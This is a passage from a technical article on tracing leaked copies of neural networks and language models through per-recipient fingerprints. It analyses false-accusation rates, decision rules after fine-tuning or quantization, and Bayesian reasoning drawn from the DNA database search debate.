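The footnote gives neither a rate nor the threshold. If the threshold was the usual one in a million, chance is a very poor explanation. With ten labels and κ = 100, a match adds about 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent recipient would need at least 68 matches to reach the threshold of 141 after 250 triggers, but would get only about 25 by chance. The probability of getting 68 or more by chance is well below one in a trillion.

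If the triggers were independent of the labels, the paper's formula would give the same guarantee for either value of κ. The footnote is therefore the clearest evidence in the paper that a calculated rate can be wrong on a real model. The situation is also realistic, because someone trying to hide a leak may well prune and retrain the model. A developer can test for this by damaging known copies in the same ways and counting accusations against each innocent recipient separately, since an average over all recipients could hide one who is accused repeatedly.

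### The 2023 and 2024 experiments

Two earlier papers from the same research group set the same one-in-a-million limit on false accusations but reported no measured rate. In *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, the researchers trained 100 small classifiers of handwritten digits and sampled 500 coalitions of each size. They needed an average of 18 triggers to identify a single leaker. They also sampled 2,500 coalitions of six, with and without further damage, and accused a guilty recipient every time.

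That paper also describes a test that can clear a suspect model. The test compares how likely each score would be for a colluder and for an innocent recipient, using score distributions the researchers estimated from merged copies. It needed an average of 226 to 301 triggers to clear an innocent model, depending on κ. The paper doesn't report how many innocent models were tested or whether any led to an accusation. Its triggers have one advantage over *BlackCATT*'s, because the researchers chose them in advance and never adjusted them to the recipients' labels.

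Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024), in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, applied the method to a model that 100 data owners trained together. They again sampled 500 coalitions and counted only missed detections. They also read a second fingerprint directly from the weights, multiplying the weights by a secret matrix to get a vector of 1,000 numbers. A recipient's score is 1 if this vector points exactly in the direction assigned to that recipient, and averages 0 if the recipient is innocent.

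The threshold for this score was set at 0.11 "to avoid false accusations", but no false-match rate was given. For an unrelated model, the 1,000 numbers point in a random direction, so the chance that a given recipient scores above 0.11 can be calculated as about one in 4,000. With 100 recipients, the chance of at least one false match is about 2.4%, thousands of times higher than the limit for each recipient in the trigger test. A threshold of about 0.18 would reduce that chance to one in a million. Six equal colluders would each score about 0.41 in an undamaged merged model, but pruning lowers their scores, so a higher threshold could miss some of them.

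### A bound for language models

Nasery and colleagues' Perinucleus method for language models has a false-match bound that needs fewer assumptions about the suspect model. Each trigger is the start of an ordinary English sentence. The developer ranks the possible next tokens by their probability under the unmarked model and skips the most likely ones, which together have 80% of the probability. The developer then picks one of the next k tokens at random, usually with k = 3, and trains the model to give that token. The response is sensible but unusual. For example, after "play a vital role" in a sentence about proteins, the marked model might continue with "as", where "in" would be more common.

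An unrelated model might favour the same three tokens, but it can't know which one the developer picked. Its chance of matching is therefore at most 1/k for each trigger. If the developer asks M triggers and requires at least m matches, where m is more than M/k, the probability of a false match is at most

exp(−(2/M) · (m − M/k)²).

With ten triggers that must all match, the bound on the false-match rate is about one in 7,000. With 300 triggers and a requirement of 156 matches, it is below one in a billion. When the researchers put 8,192 trigger–response pairs into a Llama model with 8 billion weights, more than 60% survived fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions. At 60%, a leaked copy would match about 180 of the 300 triggers, which is more than the 156 required.

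The randomness comes from the developer's choices, so the bound holds even if unrelated models closely resemble one another. But those choices must stay secret, like the codewords of a Tardos code. Nasery and colleagues recommend assuming that a trigger becomes public once the developer has tested it. The bound also applies to only one recipient's triggers, so a developer who checks 1,000 recipients must multiply it by 1,000.

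The experiments add little to the bound. Several public models usually gave each of the 1,024 chosen responses a probability of less than 10%. In a detection test with six marked models and 14 unmarked ones from different families, ten triggers were enough to separate most of the marked models from the unmarked ones. With only 14 unmarked models, one false match would be a rate of 7%.

All 14 were unrelated models, so this tested for wrong-model errors. If every recipient has its own secretly chosen responses, the bound also covers other recipients' copies, because Birch's copy contains no information about Cedar's responses. The bound doesn't cover those copies when recipients share some trigger–response pairs, as in the researchers' separate test with 2,048 copies. Birch's copy has then been trained on some of Cedar's responses and will give them much more often than chance.

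### Accusing on a single match

Zhang, He and colleagues use a simpler rule for models that write computer code. Each trigger is a meaningless string followed by the word "MODELWATERMARK", and the marked copy should respond with a string specific to the recipient, such as "giwhabbfne". They use ten triggers so the check can still work if some are lost to fine-tuning. To check a suspect model, the developer searches each response for every recipient's string and names the first recipient whose string appears, so one match out of ten triggers is enough.

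The researchers justify this by saying that an unmarked model will not produce a customised string. That is reasonable for long strings. If an unrelated model answered each of the ten triggers with 200 random lower-case letters, the chance of finding any of 1,000 recipients' ten-letter strings would be about one in 70 million.

The researchers also tested strings of only five letters. Under the same assumptions, the chance of a false match would be about 15%. Real models do not write random letters, so the actual rate could be higher or lower. Some five-letter strings, such as "print" and "index", are common in code, so a developer would have to exclude them.

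The evidence from unmarked models is very limited, because the researchers tested only the three original models from which they made the marked copies. None produced the string. They also gave the marked copies similar but incorrect triggers, and the string never appeared. This second test shows that a copy does not reveal its own fingerprint too easily, but it did not check whether one recipient's copy could produce another's string.

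They report no test of that kind, even though the method is meant to identify individual users. Their capacity test varied the length of the string, not the number of recipients. Requiring an exact match on ten letters should make wrong-recipient errors rare, because a damaged string is very unlikely to turn into someone else's. But if a response contained two recipients' strings, the developer following this rule would identify whichever recipient they checked first.

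## Naming the nearest recipient after fine-tuning or quantization

Most fingerprints degrade more gradually than a ten-letter string, which either appears in a response or doesn't. Fine-tuning or quantization flips some of the bits, which lowers the source's score towards those of innocent recipients. A developer with a threshold accuses nobody once the source's score falls below it. Under the nearest-match rule, the developer still accuses someone, and the damage makes that accusation more likely to be wrong.

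The harm from always naming the nearest recipient depends on whether the source is certain to be on the list. If it is, every recipient was equally likely to leak, and each bit has the same chance of flipping, below one half, then the nearest recipient is the most likely source. No other rule that always names someone would be right more often. A mark shared by all the copies can justify assuming that the source is on the list. An ancestry test is weaker support because the unmarked original would also pass, and a thief might have taken that. If the suspect model may come from outside the list, the rule gives innocent recipients no protection.

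### A quarter of the bits misread

Suppose every recipient has a random 48-bit codeword, and fine-tuning gives each bit in Cedar's leaked copy an independent one-in-four chance of flipping. Cedar's codeword then matches the bits read from the leaked copy in 36 places on average. As before, the most matches by any innocent recipient is typically 35 among 1,000 recipients and 39 among 100,000.

If Cedar scores s, the chance that the developer names Cedar, with ties broken at random, is

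[(1 − q(s + 1))^N − (1 − q(s))^N] / (N · f(s)).

Here q(s) is the chance that one innocent recipient scores at least s, and f(s) is the chance of scoring exactly s. Averaging over Cedar's possible scores gives the second column of the table. The thresholds are the earlier ones for a list-wide limit of one in a million.

| Recipients (N) | Nearest match is an innocent recipient | Threshold | Cedar reaches the threshold |
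|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5% | 42 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 15.8% | 43 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 38.2% | 44 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 62.6% | 45 | 0.08% |
| 100,000 | 81.1% | 46 | 0.01% |

With 10 recipients, the nearest match is a good guess. With 1,000, more than a third of accusations are wrong, even though the damage to Cedar's copy is the same. With 100,000, Cedar's average score is three below the typical highest score among innocent recipients, and four accusations in five are wrong.

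The threshold protects innocent recipients at every list length, but Cedar almost always escapes identification. A developer with 1,000 recipients could tolerate a list-wide false-accusation rate of 1%, which would lower the threshold to 39. Cedar would then reach it 20% of the time. A longer codeword would help much more. With 200 random bits and the same damage, the developer could keep the one-in-a-million limit and still catch Cedar about 89% of the time.

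### Requiring a lead over the runner-up

One safeguard is to accuse the highest-scoring recipient only if their score exceeds the second-highest by several bits. The table compares this rule with threshold rules, under which the developer also accuses only the highest scorer. All rows assume 1,000 recipients and the same damage. The last column shows how often the developer would accuse someone if the suspect model did not come from any recipient's copy.

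| Rule | Names Cedar | Names an innocent recipient instead | Names someone for an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest match | 61.8% | 38.2% | 100% |
| Lead of 3 bits | 32.5% | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| Threshold of 38 | 31.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Lead of 4 bits | 21.9% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Threshold of 39 | 20.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Threshold of 44 | 0.3% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |

When Cedar's copy is the source, requiring a lead of four bits identifies Cedar slightly more often than a threshold of 39 does, with about the same risk of accusing someone else. When the model is unrelated, the lead rule is more than twice as likely as the threshold to produce an accusation. A lead is therefore a sensible substitute for a threshold only when the developer has already established that the source is on the list.

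Requiring a fixed lead over the second-highest score produces fewer false accusations as the list grows, whereas a fixed threshold produces more. With an unrelated model and a required lead of four bits, the developer would accuse someone 15% of the time with 10 recipients, 1.9% with 1,000 and 0.4% with 100,000. The highest scores are closer together on a long list, so a large gap between the top two is rarer. A developer who tests a lead rule on a long list and then uses it on a short one will make more false accusations than expected.

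The rule also fails against a coalition. If Cedar and Damson contribute equally to a merged copy, their scores will be close, and the developer will accuse neither of them even if both score far above everyone else.

### When fine-tuning erases responses

Nasery and colleagues use a nearest-match rule for language models fingerprinted with trigger–response pairs. Fine-tuning mostly makes the model forget pairs, which is easier to tolerate than flipped bits. The developer prepares M pairs and gives each pair to each copy at random, with probability p. To trace a suspect model, the developer tries all M triggers. Each expected response adds one point to every copy that was given that pair, and the developer names the copy with the most points, with no minimum score required.

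The researchers tested this with 2,048 copies and p = 0.243. The paper gives the expected scores as Np for the leaked copy and Np² for any other copy, but it defines N as the number of copies and M as the number of pairs, so the scores should be Mp and Mp². With 2,048 pairs, M equals N, and the scores are 498 and 121 either way. With 4,096 pairs, the correct scores are 995 and 242.

In that test, coalitions of three compared their copies' answers to avoid detection. Once M exceeded about 2,048, the developer named a coalition member nearly every time. The paper does not count wrong names separately, but under this rule the developer always names someone, so whenever it fails to name a coalition member, it accuses an innocent recipient.

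In separate tests, the researchers fine-tuned a marked Llama model with 8 billion weights on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions. The model kept 77% of 1,024 responses, compared with just over 60% of the 8,192 responses mentioned earlier. A model with 1 billion weights kept close to half of 8,192 responses. Averaging the larger model's weights equally with those of an unmarked relative preserved about 61% of 1,024 responses. Putting instructions in front of every prompt reduced the share of responses kept from 99% to 55%, but marking the model with such instructions in place raised it to 98.5%.

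These losses would hardly affect which recipient is the nearest match, because a forgotten response lowers the source's score without raising any particular recipient's. If 77% of the leaked copy's 498 responses survived, the source would score about 383. Other copies would average 93, and the best of them would typically reach about 122. Even if only ten responses survived, the chance that any other copy also held all ten pairs would be 0.15%. But if only five survived, an average of 1.7 innocent copies would tie with the source, and the developer would choose wrongly slightly more than half the time.

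This is a calculation, and it assumes that the suspect model gives no expected responses by accident. Nasery and colleagues did not trace copies after fine-tuning them, and they leave the combination of fine-tuning and collusion to future work. Their proof for coalitions would not cover that combination, because it assumes that the coalition must give a response whenever all its members' copies agree on it, and fine-tuning can make a merged copy forget that response.

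An unrelated model is a more serious problem. Suppose one happens to give the expected response to 10 of the 2,048 triggers. Each copy holds about a quarter of the pairs, so most copies score 2 or 3. But among 2,048 copies, the best will almost certainly score at least 7, and the developer will name its recipient, even though a copy that had really leaked would have scored in the hundreds.

A threshold would prevent this with almost no drawback. Under the researchers' false-match bound, an unrelated model would accidentally match at most 166 of the 498 pairs in the named copy on average. The chance of it reaching a score of 383 is at most about 10⁻⁸².

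### Sixteen symbols and 10,000 recipients

Liu and colleagues tested tracing on longer lists with a system called PPMoE. It marks mixture-of-experts language models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Each codeword has 16 positions with one of four symbols in each, which allows about 4.3 billion codewords. They train one small add-on for each symbol at each position, 64 in all, and make a recipient's copy by adding the 16 that match its codeword to the model's weights.

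Each position has its own secret trigger. When the trigger comes before a prompt, the add-on steers the router to an expert reserved for that symbol. The developer can read the codeword in three ways:

- **From the routing:** run 24 prompts with each trigger, and accept a symbol if the suspect model chooses its reserved expert much more often than the unmarked original does.
- **From the weights:** subtract the original's weights from the suspect's, and estimate how much of each add-on the difference contains. An estimate of at least 0.5 counts as present. In undamaged copies, the estimates were above 0.9998 for add-ons that were present and about 0.0001 for the rest.
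- **From the outputs:** build trial copies with different symbols, and keep the symbols that make the suspect's responses most probable. Revise one position at a time until nothing changes.

The researchers named the right recipient every time, whether they used the routing or the weights. They tested five models, with lists of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 recipients. The results are strong evidence that a developer can read undamaged copies, but little evidence of how a longer list affects accuracy. Because the researchers read every symbol correctly and no two recipients had the same codeword, a longer list could not cause a mistake in these tests.

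A longer list of recipients matters once the developer misreads a symbol, and PPMoE's codewords can be very similar. The researchers draw them using Tardos's method, which makes some symbols much more common than others at each position. As a result, two recipients have the same symbol at half the positions on average, compared with a quarter if all four symbols were equally likely.

By a rough calculation, several thousand pairs among 10,000 recipients would have codewords that differ at just one position. In such a pair, misreading a single symbol could turn one recipient's codeword into the other's. If the symbols were drawn evenly, there would be fewer than one such pair on average. Tardos scores would give less weight to matches on common symbols, but they cannot help if the symbols read from the leaked copy match the wrong codeword exactly. For most of their other tests, Liu and colleagues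 drew the symbols evenly, which makes the copies easier to tell apart.

The researchers sometimes misread a single symbol when they worked from outputs. They read 16 copies of each model with prompts from three collections of text, for a total of 240 readings. They recovered the complete codeword in 234 readings when they used up to 32 tokens of text per query, and in 239 when they had the full probabilities for the first token. The published symbol accuracies imply that each of the seven failed readings had exactly one wrong symbol. The paper does not report whether any of the seven would have pointed to another recipient. The identification rate it uses in other tests counts only correct names, so a failure in those tests could be a wrong name or no name.

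### PPMoE's comparison with the unmarked original

The developer accepts a symbol read from outputs only if the trial copy fits the suspect's responses better than the original model does. Every marked copy passed this check and every unmarked original failed it, so the paper reports no false positives.

Each original was almost bound to be the best explanation of its own responses. Averaged over everything a model might output, no other model can assign those outputs a higher log-probability than the model itself does.

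A model from another developer would be a harder test, because neither the original nor any marked copy fits its responses well. Using the same responses to pick the symbols and to test them also biases the check towards accepting those symbols. The check requires no minimum margin, and the paper classifies a model as marked if even one position passes. If an unrelated model had an independent 5% chance of passing at each of the 16 positions, the developer would classify it as marked 56% of the time.

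### PPMoE after fine-tuning and quantization

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned marked copies very lightly, using only 600 examples over 300 steps. They still read at least 98% of the symbols correctly from the routing, and 100% from the outputs. But at 98% per symbol, if the errors were independent, the developer would read all 16 symbols of a codeword correctly only 72% of the time.

The next table shows the share of symbols read correctly after two advanced quantization methods, GPTQ and SpinQuant. The ranges cover the five models tested with GPTQ and the four tested with SpinQuant.

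| Quantization | Routing | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTQ, 2 bits | 1.6–18.8% | 100% | 100% |
| SpinQuant, 4 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SpinQuant, 3 bits | 100% | 95.3–100% | 90.9–100% |
| SpinQuant, 2 bits | 3.1–23.4% | 1.6–34.4% | 4.3–11.9% |

At 4 bits, a common setting for running models on small machines, neither method caused any errors. The 2-bit models were useless as language models, so their fingerprints matter little. Rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value did more damage, and at 4 bits accuracy from the outputs fell as low as 84.4%. If errors were independent, only about 7% of codewords would be fully correct at that accuracy, and the developer would need a rule for partial matches.

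The very low accuracies in the table are probably due to the thresholds for individual symbols, which left damaged positions blank instead of letting them produce false evidence. Guessing one of four symbols would be right about 25% of the time, so an accuracy of 1.6% suggests that most positions produced no symbol.

The paper reports how often the researchers named the right recipient after one kind of severe damage, the removal of experts from the marked layers. With a quarter of the experts removed, they read between 69% and 77% of the symbols correctly from the routing and still named the right recipient out of 10,000 at least 90% of the time. With half removed, they named the right one between 12% and 73% of the time, depending on the model. These results imply that they matched incomplete codewords to the list, although the paper doesn't specify the matching rule. It also doesn't show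 how many of the failures were accusations against innocent recipients. Readings from the weights stayed perfect throughout, so a developer who has the files has good reason to check them before naming anyone.

### A shared mark, then the nearest recipient

*FedTracker* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2022), an older system, makes the nearest-match rule safer by checking for a shared mark first. It is designed for models that several clients train together without pooling their data. A central server puts the same mark in every copy and a separate fingerprint in each client's copy. If a suspect model responds correctly to enough of the shared mark's triggers, the group concludes that the model is theirs and then suspects the client with the highest fingerprint score.

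The shared mark protects against wrong-model errors, but it can outlast the fingerprint. Shao and colleagues put the two in different parts of the model to reduce interference between them, so later changes may damage one more than the other. If the shared mark survives and the fingerprint doesn't, the group knows that a client's copy leaked but has almost no evidence about which client's. The rule still names a client, so every failed tracing of a leaked copy leads to an accusation against an innocent client, as with Nasery and colleagues' rule.

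Shao and colleagues also wanted to avoid ties. Counting matching bits gives whole numbers, so two clients can easily come equal first. In the 48-bit example with 1,000 recipients, this happens in about 20% of readings. Their alternative score uses the numbers from which the developer reads the bits:

score = Σ min(δ, bⱼ · fⱼ).

Here fⱼ is bit j of the client's fingerprint, written as 1 or −1, and bⱼ is the number read from the weights at that position. A clear match adds at most δ points to the client's score, a doubtful one adds almost nothing, and a clear mismatch subtracts points.

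This score uses information that a simple count ignores, so it should identify the source more often. But it can hide a useful warning. When two clients have equal bit counts, the tie is a reason to doubt either accusation, while a continuous score will nearly always put one of them slightly ahead. The developer should therefore look at the size of the lead as well as the ranking.

### Rules that can return no name

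*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that allows for this doubt. It also covers jointly trained language models, and gives each client's copy a secret trigger word that should produce a preset response. The server tests every client's trigger on the suspect model and measures how often the response appears. It names a client if that client's rate is at least 90% and every other client's is below 90%, and otherwise names nobody.

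In the main tests, with ten clients, the correct triggers worked between 95% and 100% of the time. After further fine-tuning, the rates were nearly all above or close to 90%, and after quantization they stayed above 95%. Other clients' triggers worked less than 10% of the time on average. A client whose rate fell to 88% would not be identified under the 90% rule, although its rate would probably be far higher than any other client's. The nearest-match rule would identify that client, and so would a lower threshold, which would still guard against false matches with unrelated models.

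The paper reports these average rates and does not count wrong names separately from failures to name anyone. With ten clients, if the nine other clients' triggers work less than 10% of the time on average for a given copy, none of the nine can reach the 90% threshold. With 100 clients, as many as ten innocent clients could exceed the threshold at the same average. A developer with many clients therefore needs to know the highest rate among innocent clients as well as the average.

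Error-correcting codes offer another way to return no name. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents SimPrint, which stores the identity of a model's owner in the model's answers to ordinary two-choice questions. The code expands the 64-bit identity to 192 bits, one per question, so that the developer can correct mistakes. These form 24 groups of eight, and the developer can recover the identity if no more than eight groups contain errors. A group made unreadable by unclear answers counts half as much as a wrong one, so the developer can tolerate up to 16 unreadable groups if the rest are correct. Beyond these limits, the developer rejects the model without naming anyone.

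Hong and colleagues recovered the exact identity from all three models they tested after 4-bit quantization with GPTQ. Recovery can succeed with only eight of the 24 groups correct, if the other 16 are unreadable. Bit accuracy, the share of the 192 questions that the model answers as intended, counts unclear answers as wrong, so it could in principle have been as low as 33% even though every recovery succeeded. Because SimPrint gives every copy the same owner's identity, these tests measured whether the developer could recognise the model, not whether the wrong recipient might be accused.

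If a developer gave each recipient its own identity, the code would have an advantage over PPMoE's randomly drawn codewords, because any two codewords would differ in at least 17 of the 24 groups. If every group were readable, Cedar's copy would decode as Birch's only if damage changed at least nine groups to exactly the values in Birch's codeword. Unreadable groups lower that number, and with 16 of them a single changed group could be enough. Random damage is far more likely to produce a reading that decodes to no recipient than one that decodes to the wrong recipient.

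The drawback is that the developer can discard strong evidence. In one test, Hong and colleagues changed the weights too strongly when adding the fingerprint. The model gave 174 of the 192 intended answers, a bit accuracy of 90.6%, but recovery failed because the 18 wrong or unclear answers were spread over too many groups. With random 192-bit codewords and 1,000 recipients, a developer who counted matches instead would need only 138 to keep the list-wide false-accusation rate below one in a million.

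## From a match to the probability of guilt

Suppose a developer checks a suspect model against 1,000 recipients, each with a single-comparison false-match rate of 0.0001, and one recipient matches. The list-wide false-accusation rate is 9.5%. The probability that the matching recipient is guilty depends on how often matching recipients are innocent, which neither rate measures. Subtracting either rate from 100% to get a probability of guilt, 99.99% or 90.5%, is a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. A committee of the US National Research Council warned against it in the National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, a 1996 chapter on DNA evidence.

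"Guilty" here means only that the suspect model came from that recipient's copy.

### Three ways to get a single match

The probability of guilt also depends on two other probabilities. The first, g, is the prior probability that the source is on the list, judged before anyone sees the scores. The second, d, is the probability that the true source matches. This example uses g = 50% and d = 80%. It assumes that there is one source, that every recipient is equally likely to be it, and that false matches are independent.

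The table shows how many of 10,000 hypothetical investigations of this kind end with exactly one match. In 5,000 of them the source is on the list, and in the other 5,000 the suspect model came from somewhere else. The last column repeats the count for a fingerprint so damaged that the true source matches only 10% of the time.

| What happened | Source matches 80% of the time | Source matches 10% of the time |
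|---|---|---|
| The source matched | 3,620 | 452 |
| The source was on the list but missed, and an innocent recipient matched | 90 | 407 |
| The source was not on the list, and an innocent recipient matched | 452 | 452 |
| Chance that the matched recipient is the source | 87% | 34% |

With an undamaged fingerprint, the matched recipient is the source 87% of the time. With the damaged one, nearly two out of three lone matches point to an innocent recipient. The false-match rate p is the same in both columns, but damage removed most of the correct matches that used to outnumber the false ones.

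The general formula, a case of Bayes' rule, divides the first row by the sum of all three:

P(source | one match) = gd / [gd + g(1 − d)(N − 1)p/(1 − p) + (1 − g)Np].

When p is small, this is almost the same as a simpler statement about odds:

odds of guilt ≈ gd / [Np(1 − gd)].

Here gd is the chance that the source is on the list and matches, and Np is the expected number of false matches on a list of innocent recipients. In the first case the odds of guilt are 0.4 to 0.06, or 6.7 to 1. In the second case they are 0.05 to 0.095, or about 1 to 2.

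A low detection rate is therefore harmful only when it is low relative to Np. If the developer could keep d at 10% while cutting p to one in a million, the probability of guilt would rise from 34% to 98%. But raising the match threshold to cut p also lowers d. In the earlier 48-bit example, with a quarter of the bits misread, 1,000 recipients and the same 50% prior, raising the threshold from 39 to 44 increases the probability of guilt after a lone match from about 94% to about 99.95%. It also reduces the chance that the true source reaches the threshold from a fifth to 0.3%.

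### Choosing the prior

The 50% prior was arbitrary, but it has a precedent in paternity testing. Laboratories routinely assume even odds before looking at the genetic evidence and call the result the "probability of paternity". The National Academies committee pointed out that this name is accurate only if the prior is one half. For criminal cases, it thought anyone who uses Bayes' rule at all would do best to show the answer for a range of priors. The next table does this for 1,000 recipients.

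| Prior chance that the source is on the list | p = 1 in 10,000, source matches 80% | p = 1 in 10,000, source matches 10% | p = 1 in a million, source matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% | 9% | 91% |
| 50% | 87% | 34% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | 50% | 99% |
| 100% | 98% | 53% | 99% |

The prior should depend mostly on how the developer found the suspect model. A high prior is justified if the model carries a mark shared by every copy, and a somewhat lower one if an ancestry test links it to the developer's model. If the developer is screening thousands of public models and only one in 1,000 derives from a recipient's copy, the prior is 0.1%. A lone match under the conditions in the first column would then be correct less than 1% of the time.

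For the badly damaged fingerprint in the middle column, the probability of guilt reaches only 53% even when the source is certain to be on the list, because the check can still match the wrong recipient.

Some recipients may also be more likely than others to be the source before any fingerprints are checked, so the same score from the same list can justify an accusation in one case and not in another. Suppose g is still 50% and d is still 80%, but download logs or earlier leaks make Cedar ten times as likely as the average recipient to be the source. If Cedar is the only match, the probability that it is guilty is then 98.5%. If Cedar were instead a tenth as likely as average, perhaps because it had deleted its copy months before the leak, the probability would be 40%.

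### Using the score instead of a pass or fail

A recipient who matches in 47 of 48 places is under more suspicion than one who barely passes, and the calculation so far ignores this. *Forensic Identification* (2012), a paper on searching DNA databases for a person or their relatives, gives a formula that uses every result on the list. In the notation used here, the probability that recipient i is the source is

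rᵢgᵢ / (r₁g₁ + r₂g₂ + … + r_N g_N + g₀).

Here gᵢ is the prior for recipient i, and g₀ is the prior that the source is not on the list. The likelihood ratio rᵢ says how many times more probable recipient i's result is if that recipient is the source than if it is not. For a 48-bit random codeword with a quarter of the bits misread, a recipient with s matching bits has

r = 1.5^s × 0.5^(48 − s),

so each extra matching bit triples the ratio. It is about 530 for 36 matches, 14,400 for 39 and 3.5 million for 44.

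If a 50% prior is split evenly among 1,000 recipients, each starts with a 0.05% probability of guilt. Innocent recipients' likelihood ratios average 1 in expectation. If the other 999 recipients' ratios also average 1 in this case, the probability of guilt is about 21% for a recipient who scores 36, 88% for one who scores 39 and 99.9% for one who scores 44. The probability for a recipient known only to have passed a threshold of 39 is higher, at 94%, because some recipients who pass score much higher than 39. A developer who reports only that a recipient passed therefore overstates the probability of guilt for someone who barely passed.

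The ratios depend on the assumed rate of damage, which the developer has to estimate by damaging copies of its own.

### The dispute over DNA database searches

Police who have DNA from a crime scene but no suspect can compare it with a database of profiles. Forensic statisticians have argued for decades about whether a match found this way is weaker evidence than a match with someone the police already suspected.

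The National Research Council's committee thought so, and explained why with coins. If someone tosses 20 coins, the chance that all of them land heads is about one in a million, so such a result would be a reason to doubt that the coins are fair. If someone repeats the experiment often enough, 20 heads will turn up sooner or later and will prove nothing. Searching a database is like repeating the experiment. The committee's argument then runs:

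1. Suppose that the person who left the DNA is not in the database.
2. The chance that at least one of the N profiles matches anyway is at most Np.
3. If Np is very small and a profile does match, reject the supposition and conclude that the matching profile belongs to the person who left the DNA.

So the number to report is Np. With 1,000 profiles and a match probability of one in a million, Np is one in 1,000. The Bonferroni correction uses the same multiplication. Stockmarr reached a similar conclusion in 1999, and Storvik and Egeland call this approach the "np rule" in *The DNA database search controversy revisited* (2006).

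Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database*, argued the opposite from different premises:

1. The strength of evidence against a suspect is its likelihood ratio, comparing "this suspect is the source" with "this suspect is not".
2. The evidence from a search has two parts. The suspect matches, and everyone else in the database does not.
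3. The suspect's own match is worth the same however the police came to test it.
4. The other people's failure to match counts slightly against the suspect. If the suspect were not the source, one of them might have been, and would probably have matched.

On this view the search makes the evidence a little stronger. Balding and Donnelly test the committee's reasoning by imagining a database of everyone on earth and an error-free laboratory. If exactly one person matches, that person must be the source. Yet by the committee's reasoning the match would be worthless, because the search was certain to find one.

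They also compare two trials with identical evidence. In one, a weak eyewitness leads the police to a man whose DNA then matches. In the other, a database search finds the man first and the police find the eyewitness later. A jury seems to have no reason to reach different verdicts. It also seems not to matter whether a developer finds suspicious download logs before or after checking the fingerprints.

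Both arguments are valid because they are about different hypotheses. The committee tested whether the source is in the database, and Balding and Donnelly asked whether one particular person is the source. The worked example, with d = 80% and a 50% prior, shows how both can be true.

| | Is the source on the list? | Is this recipient the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1,999 |
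| Likelihood ratio of the lone match | 8.2 | 13,300 |
| Posterior odds | 8.2 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Posterior probability | 89% | 87% |

The likelihood ratios differ greatly, but so do the prior odds, and the final probabilities differ by only two percentage points. That difference comes from cases in which the source was on the list but escaped detection, leaving an innocent recipient as the only match. Balding and Donnelly say the two likelihood ratios differ by a factor of N, which is approximately right when the source is unlikely to be on the list. Here the factor is larger, about 1,600, and it would be almost 2,000 with a perfect detection rate.

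The 13,300 is 8,000 (d divided by p) from the recipient's own match, multiplied by 1.67 from ruling out the other 999. A developer who checked only this recipient would be 80% sure that the recipient was guilty, and checking everyone else and finding no match raises that to 87%. With the damaged fingerprint, the second factor shrinks to 1.05, because failing to match hardly rules a recipient out. Balding and Donnelly allow for missed detections in an appendix and find that they reduce the benefit of excluding others but don't reverse it.

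A second match changes the probability of guilt. If two recipients match in the worked example and only one can be the source, each has about a 47% probability of being guilty. This is a good reason to check the whole list even after one recipient has matched.

### Which argument applies to a list of recipients

Most experts favor the likelihood ratio, according to Storvik and Egeland. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) reports that most Bayesian statisticians do too. *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* adds that the choice of statistical method can't fully explain the disagreement, since Stockmarr also used likelihood ratios.

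*Forensic identification* (2012) separates three questions that people confuse in this debate: whether the source is in the database, whether a named matching person is the source, and how often a lone match is the source, whoever that is. The third concerns the system's reliability, and a developer can answer it before any leak. When all recipients start out equally suspect, the second and third questions have the same answer, 87%. When they don't, as with Cedar's download logs, the answers differ, and an accusation should rest on the figure for the named recipient.

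So Balding and Donnelly's question is the right one for a developer about to accuse one company. The committee's Np is the right number earlier, when the developer is choosing a threshold and wants to know how often the system will accuse somebody over a model that has nothing to do with anyone on the list.

The danger in Balding and Donnelly's approach is that a developer may mistake a likelihood ratio of 13,300 for proof, even though each recipient on a list of 1,000 starts at odds of only 1 to 1,999. Balding and Donnelly acknowledge that the overall case against someone found by a search may be much weaker than the case against an ordinary suspect, since there may be no other evidence. The calculation has to account for the length of the list exactly once. A developer who starts from even odds against the matched recipient leaves it out and gets a 99.99% probability of guilt, while one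 who starts from 1 to 1,999 and also divides the likelihood ratio by 1,000 counts it twice and gets less than 1%.

Balding and Donnelly's conclusion is also easy to misapply to lists of recipients, because they differ from DNA databases. A person added to a DNA database could have committed the crime anyway, so testing them can only narrow the field of suspects, whereas giving a model to another recipient creates a new potential leaker. Searching more of a given list therefore strengthens a lone match, but a longer list weakens it. If the prior that the source is on the list stays at 50%, each recipient's share of that prior shrinks as more copies are handed out. A lone match then means guilt 99.9% of the time with 10 recipients, 98.5% with 100, 87% with 1,000 and 40% with 10,000.

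*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) proposes that Balding is right when the expected number of chance matches is far below one, as with modern DNA profiles, and that Stockmarr is right when it is far above one, as with mass surveillance. Its DNA example has a likelihood ratio of about 10¹², which far outweighs a prior of one in a million. The boundary is a useful rule of thumb for DNA, where the true source nearly always matches, but it is too lenient for damaged fingerprints. In the 34% example, the expected number of chance matches is only 0.1, yet the lone match is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. The developer should therefore compare the expected number of chance matches, Np, with gd rather than with one.

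### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI searched for it in databases covering more than 47 million people. The FBI wrongly matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The fullest account of the error is the US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

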